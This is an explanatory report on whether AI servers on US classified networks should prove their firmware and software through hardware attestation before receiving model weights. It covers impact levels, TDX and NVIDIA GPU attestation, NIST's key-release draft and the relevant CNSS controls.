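# Hardware attestation for AI on classified US government networks

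## Classified networks, impact levels and the idea of attestation

Hardware attestation lets a computer prove which firmware and software it started with, using a cryptographic key held inside one of its chips. Cloud companies already sell it to customers who want some assurance about machines they do not own. The United States government now runs commercial AI models on networks that carry classified information, which raises the question of whether policy should require a server on such a network to give that proof before it receives a model or the data the model will work on. The answer depends largely on the network, because the public rules for military cloud services stop at Secret, while the government's plans for AI cover higher classification levels.

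### Classification and permission to operate

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, classifies national security information by the harm its disclosure could do. Disclosure could cause damage to national security if the information is Confidential, serious damage if it is Secret, and exceptionally grave damage if it is Top Secret. To get access, a person needs a clearance at the right level and a work reason to see the particular information.

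Two further restrictions can also apply at these levels. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence, usually about sources and methods, that agencies divide into compartments. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance can read only the compartments to which an agency has admitted them. A special access program imposes tighter handling than the level alone requires, often to protect a weapon or an operation. Neither is a fourth level, and a special access program can hold Secret material. The phrase "above Secret" is therefore imprecise. It covers Top Secret networks, but people often also use it for compartmented and special access networks, which have their own rules.

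Computer systems, like people, need permission. An authorizing official, a named government official, accepts the risk of running a system and signs an authority to operate. For cloud services, the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025; older documents say DoD) adds a step before that signature. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out the procedure in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the rulebook for organizations that provide cloud services to the department. DISA first assesses the service and, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorization at a particular level of sensitivity. The program that wants to use the service, which DISA calls the mission owner, then takes that authorization to its own authorizing official, who decides whether to accept the risk for the program's information.

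The provisional authorization covers one service, not the whole company. A software product that runs on another firm's authorized cloud inherits some of that cloud's compliance but still needs its own authorization. This rule would seem to cover an AI model sold as a hosted service, so its developer could not simply rely on the underlying cloud's authorization. DISA can revoke an authorization when a provider stops complying, though it describes revocation as an extreme measure. If the department ever required attestation for AI at the Secret level, these two decisions would be the natural places to impose it.

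### The impact levels

The level in a provisional authorization is an Impact Level, or IL. DISA defines the levels by the sensitivity of the information and the harm that would follow from losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The numbering skips 1 and 3 because DISA merged those levels into 2 and 4 in 2015. In the table, NIPRNet is the department's unclassified network and SIPRNet is its Secret network.

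| Level | Information | Who may share the service | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some low-sensitivity unclassified information | Anyone the provider chooses to sell to, including the public | Internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, meaning unclassified material that a law or policy requires agencies to protect, and other mission data | Federal, state, local and tribal government, companies that support them, and in some cases other companies | NIPRNet for most of the department; private or internet links for others |
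| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies, the department, and contractors operating systems for them | NIPRNet for most of the department; private or internet links for others |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal agencies, the department, and contractors operating Secret systems for it | SIPRNet or other approved circuits |

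Assigning an impact level takes judgement. DISA uses the same phrase, a "serious adverse effect", for the harm from disclosure at IL4, IL5 and IL6. The controls separate IL4 from the other two, because DISA sets them for moderate confidentiality and integrity at IL2 and IL4, and for high at IL5 and IL6. The authorizing official who categorizes a given body of controlled unclassified information decides whether it belongs at IL5. A national security system, meaning one that handles classified information or directly supports military or intelligence missions, must be at IL5 or above even when everything in it is unclassified.

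The phrase "commercial ceiling" can refer to either of two limits on this scale. One is IL5, the highest level a provider can reach with a shared commercial service. DISA restricts IL5 customers to the government and its contractors but does not require wholly separate infrastructure. For example, Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* covers specific products at IL5, and customers must run them under a compliance product called Assured Workloads.

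An IL6 service must run on dedicated infrastructure, separate from everything else the provider runs, and only a provider under contract to a federal department or agency may offer it. DISA therefore does not consider an IL6 service "commercially available", but it expects the infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of what the provider sells commercially. This matters for attestation because it suggests that servers in a Secret cloud will often contain the same security hardware as their commercial counterparts, whether or not it is turned on. DISA's list of IL6 customers also includes contractors that operate Secret systems, and Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, reported that Amazon Web Services had opened a cloud for companies with classified work of their own.

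The other limit is at IL6, where the published guide ends. DISA leaves missions above Secret to "existing applicable DOD policies" and repeats the exclusion in the companion volume for users of cloud services, *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025). It adds only that the intelligence community offers approved cloud services at higher classifications, and gives an email address for enquiries.

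Companies do work above this second limit. The Department of Defense awarded its main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, in December 2022. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer, told reporters at the time that it covered unclassified, secret and top secret computing. The publicly available requirements, however, stop at IL6.

### The meaning of IL7

Officials also refer to a level above Impact Level 6. The War Department's May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, mentions the department's "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments" but defines neither. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reports that Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, used the term in the same way when he spoke of bringing more models to IL6 and IL7.

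The published guide has no impact level for information above Secret. According to Defense Daily's *DISA Released New Cloud Security Requirements Guide*, the first edition already excluded missions above Secret. An early text did contain a section 3.2.7, "Beyond Level 6: CSOs for Classified Information above SECRET" (a CSO is a cloud service offering), but DISA deleted it in March 2016. DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016) gives the reason only as "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy". The January 2025 edition does not restore the section.

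Journalists have had to supply a meaning for IL7. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) describes it as the most stringent level, for top secret and other highly sensitive information. Federal News Network wrote more vaguely of "highly restricted data", and Breaking Defense (2026) called the term "semi-official". Not every part of the department uses it. A U.S. Army (2025) memorandum on buying cloud services labelled Secret as IL6 and gave Top Secret no number.

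The most natural reading of IL7 is Top Secret, but this is an inference, and no public source establishes whether the label also covers compartmented or special access networks. As a result, nobody outside government can look up a list of IL7 controls, and no published text supports a vendor's or commentator's claim that IL7 does or does not require attestation.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the department announced that seven companies had agreed to deploy their AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle became the eighth later that day. The group includes model developers such as OpenAI and the startup Reflection, cloud operators such as Oracle, and NVIDIA, which designs the processors that many AI models run on. The agreements allow "lawful operational use".

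Signing an agreement does not put a working system in place. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing details, and Federal News Network reported that it was unclear when the models would become available. Breaking Defense also described the companies' AI as approved for both levels, but the official announcement does not. In it, the companies agree to provide resources for deployment, but it does not mention a provisional authorization, an authority to operate or attestation.

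Reports through September 2026 show no additions to the eight and no withdrawals. The main change concerned Anthropic, which was never on the list but had been the first AI developer to put models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes", and after talks failed it designated the company a supply chain risk. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

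The courts have disagreed about the designation. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that a federal district judge held in late August that the designation and the department's related actions were "illegal and baseless". Michael said in September that the department had acted under two different laws, and that a second case was before the federal appeals court in Washington. A federal appeals court later upheld the designation, according to the headline of ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), published on 25 September.

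Vincent's August article also covers a deployment that is easy to confuse with the classified one. On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for its own staff. Those versions are cleared for IL5, so they handle sensitive but unclassified work. Mapes has said the department wants to extend the portal to IL6 and IL7.

### Data in use and the idea of attestation

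Clearances, dedicated buildings and separate networks control who can reach a system. Attestation is a way to check what the machine itself is running, which matters because of where data is exposed.

Data is at rest when it sits on a disk, in transit when it moves across a network, and in use when it is in memory and a processor is working on it. Encryption routinely protects data at rest and in transit, but data in use is harder to protect because a processor ordinarily needs it in readable form. While an AI server is running a model, its memory holds the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model, and whatever users have typed or uploaded. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the user data on these networks may be classified. On an ordinary server, the host operating system can read both the weights and the user data, and so can an administrator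 who controls that operating system. Vetting makes administrators less likely to do this but doesn't remove their ability to do it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates to keep the host operating system and its administrators from reading its memory. Confidential computing means running workloads inside TEEs that have first passed attestation. Attestation is essential because, over a network, a genuine TEE looks much like a program pretending to be one, and the owner of the model weights needs evidence that the TEE is genuine before sending them.

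The parts fit together much as they do in a vaccine shipment. The manufacturer seals a temperature recorder into the crate. The recorder takes readings throughout the journey and, on arrival, produces a log with a signature that only it can make. An inspector checks the signature, compares the readings with the permitted temperatures and tells the hospital pharmacist whether the crate passed. The pharmacist accepts the vaccine or sends it back.

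In a computer, the recorder corresponds to the root of trust, a component, usually in silicon, that everyone has to assume works correctly because later checks depend on it. A reading corresponds to a measurement, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) of firmware, software or configuration, recorded before it runs. The signed log is the attestation. The inspector is the verifier, the permitted temperatures are the reference values, and the pharmacist is the relying party, the person or system that acts on the result. With AI, the relying party would typically be a service that holds the decryption key for the model weights and releases it only after the server has passed, which is called key release.

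Attestation compares a hash of the software with a reference value, and the two must match exactly. Changing one character of the software produces a different hash, so every legitimate update needs a new reference value, which somebody has to deliver to the verifier. This is laborious on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to networks of lower classification.

Attestation can also be used without confidential computing. A server without a TEE can still attest to the software it started with, so the relying party can confirm that the right software loaded, though an administrator may still be able to read the memory. Confidential computing depends more on attestation, because a TEE that nobody has checked gives a distant owner of model weights very little assurance that the weights are protected.

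A clean temperature log shows that the vaccine stayed cold, but not that it works. Similarly, software that matches its reference values can contain flaws, and a model on a correctly attested server can still give bad answers. The log is also reliable only if the recorder is secure, because someone who opened the recorder and copied its signing key could forge a perfect log for a crate that had been in the sun all week.

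## How an AI server proves what it is running

An AI server proves what it is running by signing a list of measurements with a key that the chip's maker has certified. The server receives the key that decrypts the model only after a separate machine has checked the signature and the list. Most of the arithmetic in running a large model happens on graphics processors (GPUs) rather than the main processor (CPU), so a full proof has to cover both.

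### The roles

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for this exchange. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the machine that has to prove what it is running the attester, the signed measurements it produces evidence, and the verifier's finding an attestation result. The document is informational and is not tied to any particular chip or protocol.

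| Role | Task | On an AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The virtual machine running the model, and each GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can collect and sign evidence properly | Usually the chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | NVIDIA for GPU firmware; whoever approves the software image for the rest |
| Verifier | Checks evidence and issues a result | A service run by a chip maker, a cloud company or the agency itself |
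| Relying party | Acts on the result | The service that guards the model's decryption key |

The verifier's owner and the relying party's owner each write their own policy, so a server can satisfy the verifier and still be refused by the relying party. One organization can also hold several roles. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that wants to run a machine learning model on its customers' devices without letting the customers see the model. The manufacturer's service releases the model, or a key to it, only after the device passes attestation. An AI company that places its weights on a government server is in much the same position.

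### The device key

The proof depends on a private key that ordinary software cannot read. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out how NVIDIA implements this on its H100 GPU in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA has published little of the design, so the researchers intercepted traffic between its drivers and the chip and compared it with NVIDIA's patents. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each GPU and certifies the matching public key.

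The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at each boot from the fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. It then uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A GPU that boots different early firmware therefore derives a different attestation key.

To check a report, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks an NVIDIA service for revoked certificates. A valid chain shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU signed the report, provided nobody has extracted the key. The report also carries measurements, because the chain does not show whether the GPU is running approved firmware.

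### Measured boot and the quote

A server starts in layers, and in measured boot each layer measures the next by hashing it before handing over control. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a BIOS in read-only memory measures a bootloader, which measures the operating system's kernel. The BIOS is the root of trust because nothing runs before it that could measure it, so the verifier has to rely on an endorser to vouch for it.

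On many servers the hashes go into a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security component with its own certified key. The TPM does not inspect the software itself and depends on other components to feed it measurements. It has only a few registers for a long series of measurements, so it combines each new one with the value already there:

new = H(old || measurement)

Suppose a register starts at zero and the server measures a bootloader B and then a kernel K. The register then holds H(H(0 || B) || K), where H is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end. If an attacker substitutes another kernel, K′, the register holds H(H(0 || B) || K′) instead. The new kernel can add further measurements, but it cannot set the register to a value of its choice. To hide the substitution, the attacker would have to find an input that hashes to the approved value, and nobody knows a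 practical way to do that if the hash function is sound. The order also matters, since measuring K before B would give a different result.

Measured boot records the software that a server starts but does not block it, whereas secure boot refuses software without an accepted signature. A server with only measured boot will start the wrong kernel and may work normally, but it can no longer produce the approved register value.

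The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and asks for a quote, which is a signed statement of the register values. The TPM signs the nonce together with the values. This prevents an attacker from saving a good quote, changing the software and then sending the saved quote again. The signature would still be valid, but the verifier would reject the quote because it contains an old nonce.

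### The confidential virtual machine

A TPM quote is evidence of how a machine booted, but a TPM does not encrypt the machine's memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. Both treat the host operating system as untrusted and give the virtual machine its own attestation report.

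Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for the results of checking such reports. Their draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), lists what a TDX report contains. One 48-byte field holds a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, and four registers of the same size accept further measurements while it runs. Another field shows whether debug mode is on, which the verifier needs to check because debug mode lets the host read the virtual machine's private memory. Software inside the virtual machine can fill a separate 64-byte field with any data, such as a nonce or a public key.

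*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how TDX signs the report. The virtual machine gets the report from the TDX module, the Intel component that manages these virtual machines, and passes it to the quoting enclave, a protected program on the same host. The enclave signs it with an attestation key, which is itself signed by a key that Intel has certified. AMD's system works in a broadly similar way. The CPU signs a report of boot measurements, and the relying party checks it against AMD's certificates.

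Schambach and colleagues also point out that encryption does not stop an administrator of Kubernetes, a system many operators use to run software across many machines, from opening a command session inside a confidential virtual machine and reading its data. The boot measurements stay the same, because the virtual machine started exactly as approved. Their system, EnclaveX, adds a module to the operating system inside the virtual machine. The module measures the AI application, a key service releases secrets only to that application, and the system disables the functions that would let an administrator dump its memory. They measured no slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. An agency that approves a software image therefore needs to check both the image's hash and who can log in to the virtual machine running it.

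### The GPU's report and its link to the CPU

The CPU's memory encryption does not cover the GPU, where the model's weights spend most of their time in memory. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode to protect them there, which works only alongside a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the sequence. The GPU boots signed firmware, and then the driver inside the virtual machine performs a key exchange with the GPU, which gives both the same secret without sending it across the connection. Attestation comes next, and programs can run on the GPU only after it succeeds.

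The CPU and GPU exchange data through shared memory that the host can read, so each side encrypts the data before placing it there. Gu and colleagues counted 44 separate keys that an H100 derives from the shared secret for its various channels. They also found that the GPU and driver encrypt the contents of their commands but leave much of the accompanying metadata readable, and that an attacker who controls the host could alter this metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. This flaw, which they reported to NVIDIA, weakens the protection of the link but does not directly expose the weights. They could not determine whether the main path for AI programs leaks anything, because NVIDIA has not published the code.

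The GPU's report contains a nonce and 64 measurement records, each with a hash of firmware or configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The verifier uses those versions to fetch the matching reference integrity manifests, which are NVIDIA's signed lists of approved measurements, and compares the records with those lists.

Large models usually need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. Blackwell encrypts that traffic in confidential mode, but Hopper leaves it unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode. According to NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, attestation in that mode also covers the switches between the GPUs and checks the layout against the expected one.

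On an AI server, software in the confidential virtual machine gathers the evidence from the CPU and GPUs. Birkholz and colleagues call the component that does this the lead attester, and a machine made of several attesters a composite device. Intel's verifier, Intel Trust Authority, accepts evidence from one virtual machine and up to eight GPUs in a single request (Intel, 2026). It checks the CPU evidence itself, normally forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's online service, and returns one signed token with both sets of results. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel Trust Authority returns no token, which is an obvious problem for an air-gapped network.

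A set of valid reports does not prove that the components are in the same server, because eight genuine GPUs in another building could sign the right nonce. Kostal and colleagues therefore propose a format with a field for whether the components are provably bound to one another, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. They want relying parties to release secrets only if every component passes and the binding holds. However, their May 2026 draft assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, which is hard to reconcile with splitting one large model across eight of them. They issued a revised version in July, and the work remains a draft.

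### Key release in NIST's draft

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, has published a working example of the last step. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) built a system that decrypts an AI model only inside an attested virtual machine. Their report, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (NIST IR 8320E), is an initial public draft from May 2026. NIST's remit excludes national security information, so the draft sets no rule for classified networks.

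Before deployment, an administrator encrypts the model, registers the decryption key with a key broker and attaches a policy to it. The broker is the relying party. Behind it stands a key management system, which holds the keys. When the server starts, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The workload, meaning the program that will run the model, creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and puts the public key into the free space in its TDX quote, then sends the quote to Intel Trust Authority.
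2. Intel Trust Authority checks the quote and returns a signed token, which includes the public key.
3. The workload sends the token to the key broker and requests the model's decryption key.
4. The broker compares the token with the reference values in its own policy. If they match, it asks the key manager for the key. The key manager applies a separate policy and, if that allows, returns the key. The broker encrypts it with a temporary key, and encrypts the temporary key with the workload's public key.
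5. The workload uses its private key to recover the temporary key, then the model key, and then decrypts the model.

Including the public key in the quote ties the delivery to the attested machine. If an attacker copied the token and presented it from another computer, the broker would still encrypt its reply with the original workload's public key, and the attacker could not decrypt it.

The two policies in step 4 are independent, and either service can refuse. Bartock and colleagues do not specify what the key manager's policy should contain. It might, for example, limit the hours when a key is available or require a person's approval. If different organizations ran the two services, each could veto the key's release.

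The demonstration uses a modest workload, a model that estimates diabetes risk from eight numbers about a patient, and runs on a Microsoft Azure virtual machine without a GPU. Some of its settings put convenience ahead of security and should not be copied. The sample configuration runs the key broker on the same virtual machine as the workload and turns off a certificate check between them. Bartock and colleagues state that the broker's policy requires an up-to-date platform, but the policy they print sets that check to "false". A successful attestation shows only that a machine met the policy, and the policy as printed would release the key to a genuine TDX machine that lacked current security updates.

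### One bad GPU out of eight

In this example, a server has a TDX virtual machine, eight Blackwell GPUs numbered GPU-0 to GPU-7, and an encrypted model on its disk. GPU-5 runs altered firmware that reports an approved version number. NVIDIA's manifest lists a hash beginning with 4c68 for the approved firmware, but the hash in GPU-5's record begins with b91e. These values are invented, but the checks in the table come from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of everything its verifier tests.

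| Check | The other seven GPUs | GPU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Device certificates are valid | Pass | Pass |
| Signature on the report is valid | Pass | Pass |
| Nonce matches | Pass | Pass |
| Verifier can fetch a manifest for the reported firmware version | Pass | Pass |
| Measurements match the manifest | Pass | **Fail** |

GPU-5 is a genuine NVIDIA product and has answered the current request, so it passes every check except the comparison of measurements. The token that Intel Trust Authority returns lists each GPU separately and includes a single overall result, which is now "false".

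The workload presents this token to the key broker, whose policy requires an overall result of "true". The token does not meet that requirement, so the broker refuses the request and does not contact the key manager. The weights stay encrypted because the only key that decrypts them is still in the key manager, and nobody on the server can override a decision made on another machine. An administrator could still copy the encrypted file, but could not run the model from it. The refusal also keeps the weights off the seven sound GPUs. A large model typically spreads its weights over all the GPUs, so GPU-5 would have held roughly an eighth of them in readable form. The operator can replace GPU-5's firmware, or start a new virtual machine without that GPU, and attest again.

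The policy should state how many GPU reports are required, because if someone left GPU-5 out of the request, the remaining seven would still pass. It also needs to require the correct software image, because that image includes the program that collects the reports.

The firmware version also matters. NVIDIA's GPUs are designed to run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so altered code should not normally start. An old but genuine release is a more likely problem, and comparing measurements may not catch it. As Gu and colleagues describe the process, the verifier chooses the manifest according to the version that the GPU reports. Old firmware would therefore match its own manifest and pass, unless NVIDIA had revoked that manifest's certificate. The token includes the version number, so an agency that has approved only the latest release can reject others in the broker's policy, but it has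 to write that rule itself. The policy printed in NIST's draft mentions only TDX, so it would have released the key to this server even if GPU-5 had been running altered or outdated firmware.

### Tying the evidence to a particular model

The measurements so far cover firmware, the operating system and perhaps the loader, the program that reads the weights from disk and copies them to the GPUs. They do not identify the model. The loader's hash is the same whether it loads the model that an agency tested, a later version with different training, or something else, so the hash shows only that an approved program loaded a model.

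The remedy is to have the loader hash the weights and put the result into the evidence before the CPU signs it. TDX provides two suitable places. The loader can add the hash to one of the registers that accept measurements at run time, using the same rule as in measured boot. Alternatively, it can use the 64-byte free space. Kostal and colleagues note that this space can hold a hash of a larger block of data, and a set of weights is such a block. Since the nonce and the workload's public key need to go there too, the loader could combine all of them:

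report data = H(nonce || public key || H(weights))

The hash function SHA-512 produces 64 bytes. A verifier that knows the nonce, the public key and the approved hash of the weights can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

The verifier still needs the loader's own measurement, because the CPU signs whatever 64 bytes it receives and cannot check them against the disk. A malicious loader could supply the approved hash and then load different weights. The loader's hash lets the verifier confirm that the program hashes the file it loads, and the hash of the weights identifies that file.

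Until the server receives the decryption key, it has only the encrypted file, so it can hash that file but not the weights inside. If the relying party wants evidence about the decrypted weights, the loader has to hash them after decryption and the virtual machine has to produce a second quote.

NIST's design handles part of the problem differently, because the broker releases a key specific to one encrypted model. That may be enough for a company worried about theft. It is less useful to an agency that wants to confirm that its answers come from the model it tested, because a server can have the key without using the file it opens. The agency would want the hash in the evidence, and would probably also want it to cover the model's standing instructions and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour.

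### After launch

All of these values describe the server at the moment of measurement. Kostal and colleagues say this of their format, and they require operators to block later changes such as adding a GPU to a running machine. They do not claim to detect an attacker who takes over an approved program after it has started. For example, if the program serving the model has a memory bug, a malicious user could send input that makes the program execute its existing instructions in a harmful order. The file on disk and the boot measurements would stay the same, so a fresh quote an hour later would look as valid as the original.

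GPU code has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues showed that an overflow in a GPU program's memory can overwrite a function's return address, which lets an attacker redirect the program. Checking the code when it loads cannot detect this redirection.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from NVIDIA, uses control-flow attestation to try to detect such attacks as they happen. Before deployment, WarpGuard records which blocks of instructions in a program may follow which. While the program runs, added code logs the order in which the blocks actually run, and a verifier checks the log against that record. Logging every GPU thread would produce far too much data, so WarpGuard keeps one log for each group of up to 32 threads that execute together. It also records which GPU program the CPU launched and from where, since an attacker might swap one approved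 program for another. In the paper's example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with a legitimate model meant for a different task.

When the earlier GPU attack was reproduced on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, the overflow sent the program into a function that should never have run. That function was part of the approved code, so a check on the code alone would have passed, but the verifier flagged the jump into it because the jump was not on the map.

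The cost was high. WarpGuard can log each function or, in more detail, each block of instructions within a function.

| Test | Logging each function | Logging each block |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models for tasks such as image recognition | 1.9 to 6.9 times slower | 15.5 to 120 times slower |
| SPECaccel, a set of GPU benchmark programs | 26.7 times slower on average | 39.3 times slower on average |

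Lindenmeier and colleagues consider the overhead moderate and acceptable for some small safety-critical devices. One image classifier still handled 82 queries a second with function-level logging. But if the best of these results held for a large language model, an agency would need nearly twice as many GPUs for the same work. By comparison, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports an overhead of about 1 to 3% for confidential computing on well-configured models. Most of WarpGuard's slowdown came from the general-purpose tools it uses to insert the logging code, so better hardware support could reduce it. CPUs already have tracing features with less than 5% overhead, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no public equivalent.

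The prototype also has significant gaps. It trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, and it does not address attacks that inject new code, although NVIDIA's GPUs can execute code from writable memory. It collects the CPU's log without checking it, and a person has to review the record of which programs the CPU launched. The GPU's log sits in memory that a compromised GPU program could alter before the CPU reads it. WarpGuard needs its map in advance, but common AI frameworks such as PyTorch sometimes generate GPU code as they run. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave that case to future work.

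## What the published rules require at Secret and above

The published security baselines for national security systems require agencies to verify a server's boot process if the server supports it, but they do not require attestation, in which the server proves the result to another machine. The two presidential memoranda of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity in these systems do not mention attestation, and neither do the main AI security sections of the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The memoranda and those sections do order officials to write further rules, and classified systems must also meet a separate set of controls beyond the baselines.

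### Impact Level 6

The IL6 rules mostly cover where the equipment is, what it connects to and who can work on it. DISA requires a provider to keep its dedicated IL6 infrastructure in a facility approved for Secret information or higher. The infrastructure has to be a closed Secret enclave that contains the management plane, the systems the provider uses to run the service.

DISA accepts logical separation inside the enclave, so two Secret missions can share a physical server with virtualization software keeping them apart. In its general discussion of shared clouds, DISA warns that the provider's privileged users and flaws in virtualization can expose customers' data. Confidential computing is meant to reduce both risks, but the separation rules for IL6 do not require it.

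A provider also needs a facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. It cannot get one until a contract has produced a DD-254 form, so a company with no classified work has to win a contract before DISA can authorize its service at IL6. Commercial clouds normally get authorization before a contract.

DISA adds several controls on the clearances and citizenship of maintenance staff at IL6 only. Administrators sign in with credentials issued for the Secret network. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes Azure Government Secret, a service that operates under these rules. It connects directly to SIPRNet, and cleared US citizens run it from three regions more than 500 miles apart.

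The technical controls are layered, starting with the High baseline of FedRAMP, the program through which federal agencies assess cloud services. DISA adds its own requirements, then the controls for national security systems at high confidentiality and high integrity, and finally an overlay for classified information. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular situation and can add controls, remove them or change their settings. Where the classified overlay conflicts with DISA's own values, the overlay takes precedence.

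Older descriptions of IL6 can be misleading on this point. Microsoft's page describes IL6 as covering information up to moderate confidentiality and integrity, which reflects an earlier edition of the guide. Microsoft's service is authorized at high, though. In the January 2025 edition, DISA gave existing IL5 and IL6 services until the end of 2025 to move to the current version of the underlying controls.

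Those controls come from NIST's catalog, Special Publication 800-53. A number in brackets after a control's code marks an enhancement, an optional addition to the basic control. Three of the enhancements that DISA requires from IL4 upwards resemble the key release that NIST demonstrated with its encrypted model. SC-12(6) and SA-9(6) keep encryption keys under the customer's control when an outside provider holds the encrypted information. SA-9(7) lets the customer check the integrity of information while it is in the provider's system.

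An agency that uses an IL6 cloud should therefore already control the keys to its stored data, so it is well placed to act as the relying party. The catalog does not require the agency to wait for an attestation report before releasing a key. These enhancements are written for the customer's information, so an AI developer that wanted the same control over its weights would probably have to negotiate it in the contract.

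### Above Secret

DISA's guide goes no higher than Secret. Above that, the rules depend on who owns the system. Intelligence systems come under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2008. The directive is public but short. It covers how officials should assess and accept risk, and separate standards cover the technical controls.

Special access programs use the Joint Special Access Program Implementation Guide. A public 2016 edition covers the controls one by one, building on the NIST catalog and the national security baselines. Individual programs can add their own requirements, which outsiders would not normally see. A Top Secret Department of War system that belongs to neither group follows the department's general risk management policy.

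CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), usually cited as CNSSI 1253, sets minimum controls for every national security system, whatever its classification. It does not override the authority of the Director of National Intelligence, so intelligence agencies can have further rules. Because CNSSI 1253 is public, the public knows more about the controls on a Top Secret server than the gap in the cloud guide suggests. The cloud-specific layer, some of the overlays and anything that individual programs have added are not public. CNSS publishes its overlays separately and keeps those marked "For Official Use Only" on a restricted website.

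### The controls closest to attestation

Under CNSSI 1253, an agency rates a system low, moderate or high for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, then looks up the controls for each rating. Five controls and enhancements in the NIST catalog are close to hardware attestation or to the isolation that a trusted execution environment provides.

| Control | What it asks for | In the CNSS baselines? |
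|---|---|---|
| IA-3(4), device attestation | Identify and authenticate a device by its configuration and known operating state | No |
| SI-7(9), verify boot process | Check the integrity of the boot process | Yes, at every integrity level |
| SI-7(10), protection of boot firmware | Protect boot firmware against unauthorized changes | Yes, at every integrity level |
| SC-39(1), hardware separation | Use hardware to help keep running processes apart | No |
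| SC-49, hardware-enforced separation and policy enforcement | Use hardware to separate security domains and enforce the policy between them | No |

The two boot controls are not in NIST's baselines for ordinary federal systems. CNSS added them for national security systems, giving the reason as "APT", or advanced persistent threat, which means a capable attacker who gets into a network and stays there. In setting its baselines, CNSS assumes that such attackers are targeting national security systems and may already be inside them, and that the organizations that run those systems contain insider threats. The committee therefore did not rely on a closed network to keep every attacker away from the boot process.

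CNSS applies SI-7(9) to "all devices capable of verification of the boot process" and SI-7(10) to "all capable devices". An agency that has servers with these features should be using them, but the wording gives it less reason to replace servers that lack them. CNSS does not name a technology for either control.

#### Verifying a boot and attesting to it

Secure boot shows the difference between the control CNSS selected and the one it left out. A server with secure boot checks signatures as it starts, and an assessor could reasonably accept this as meeting SI-7(9).

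Suppose an intruder with administrator rights turns off secure boot and starts an altered operating system. The server no longer complies, but other machines may not detect the change. The service that holds the key to an AI model still receives a request from a server it recognizes. If that service required attestation, it would also receive a measurement of the altered system and could refuse to release the key.

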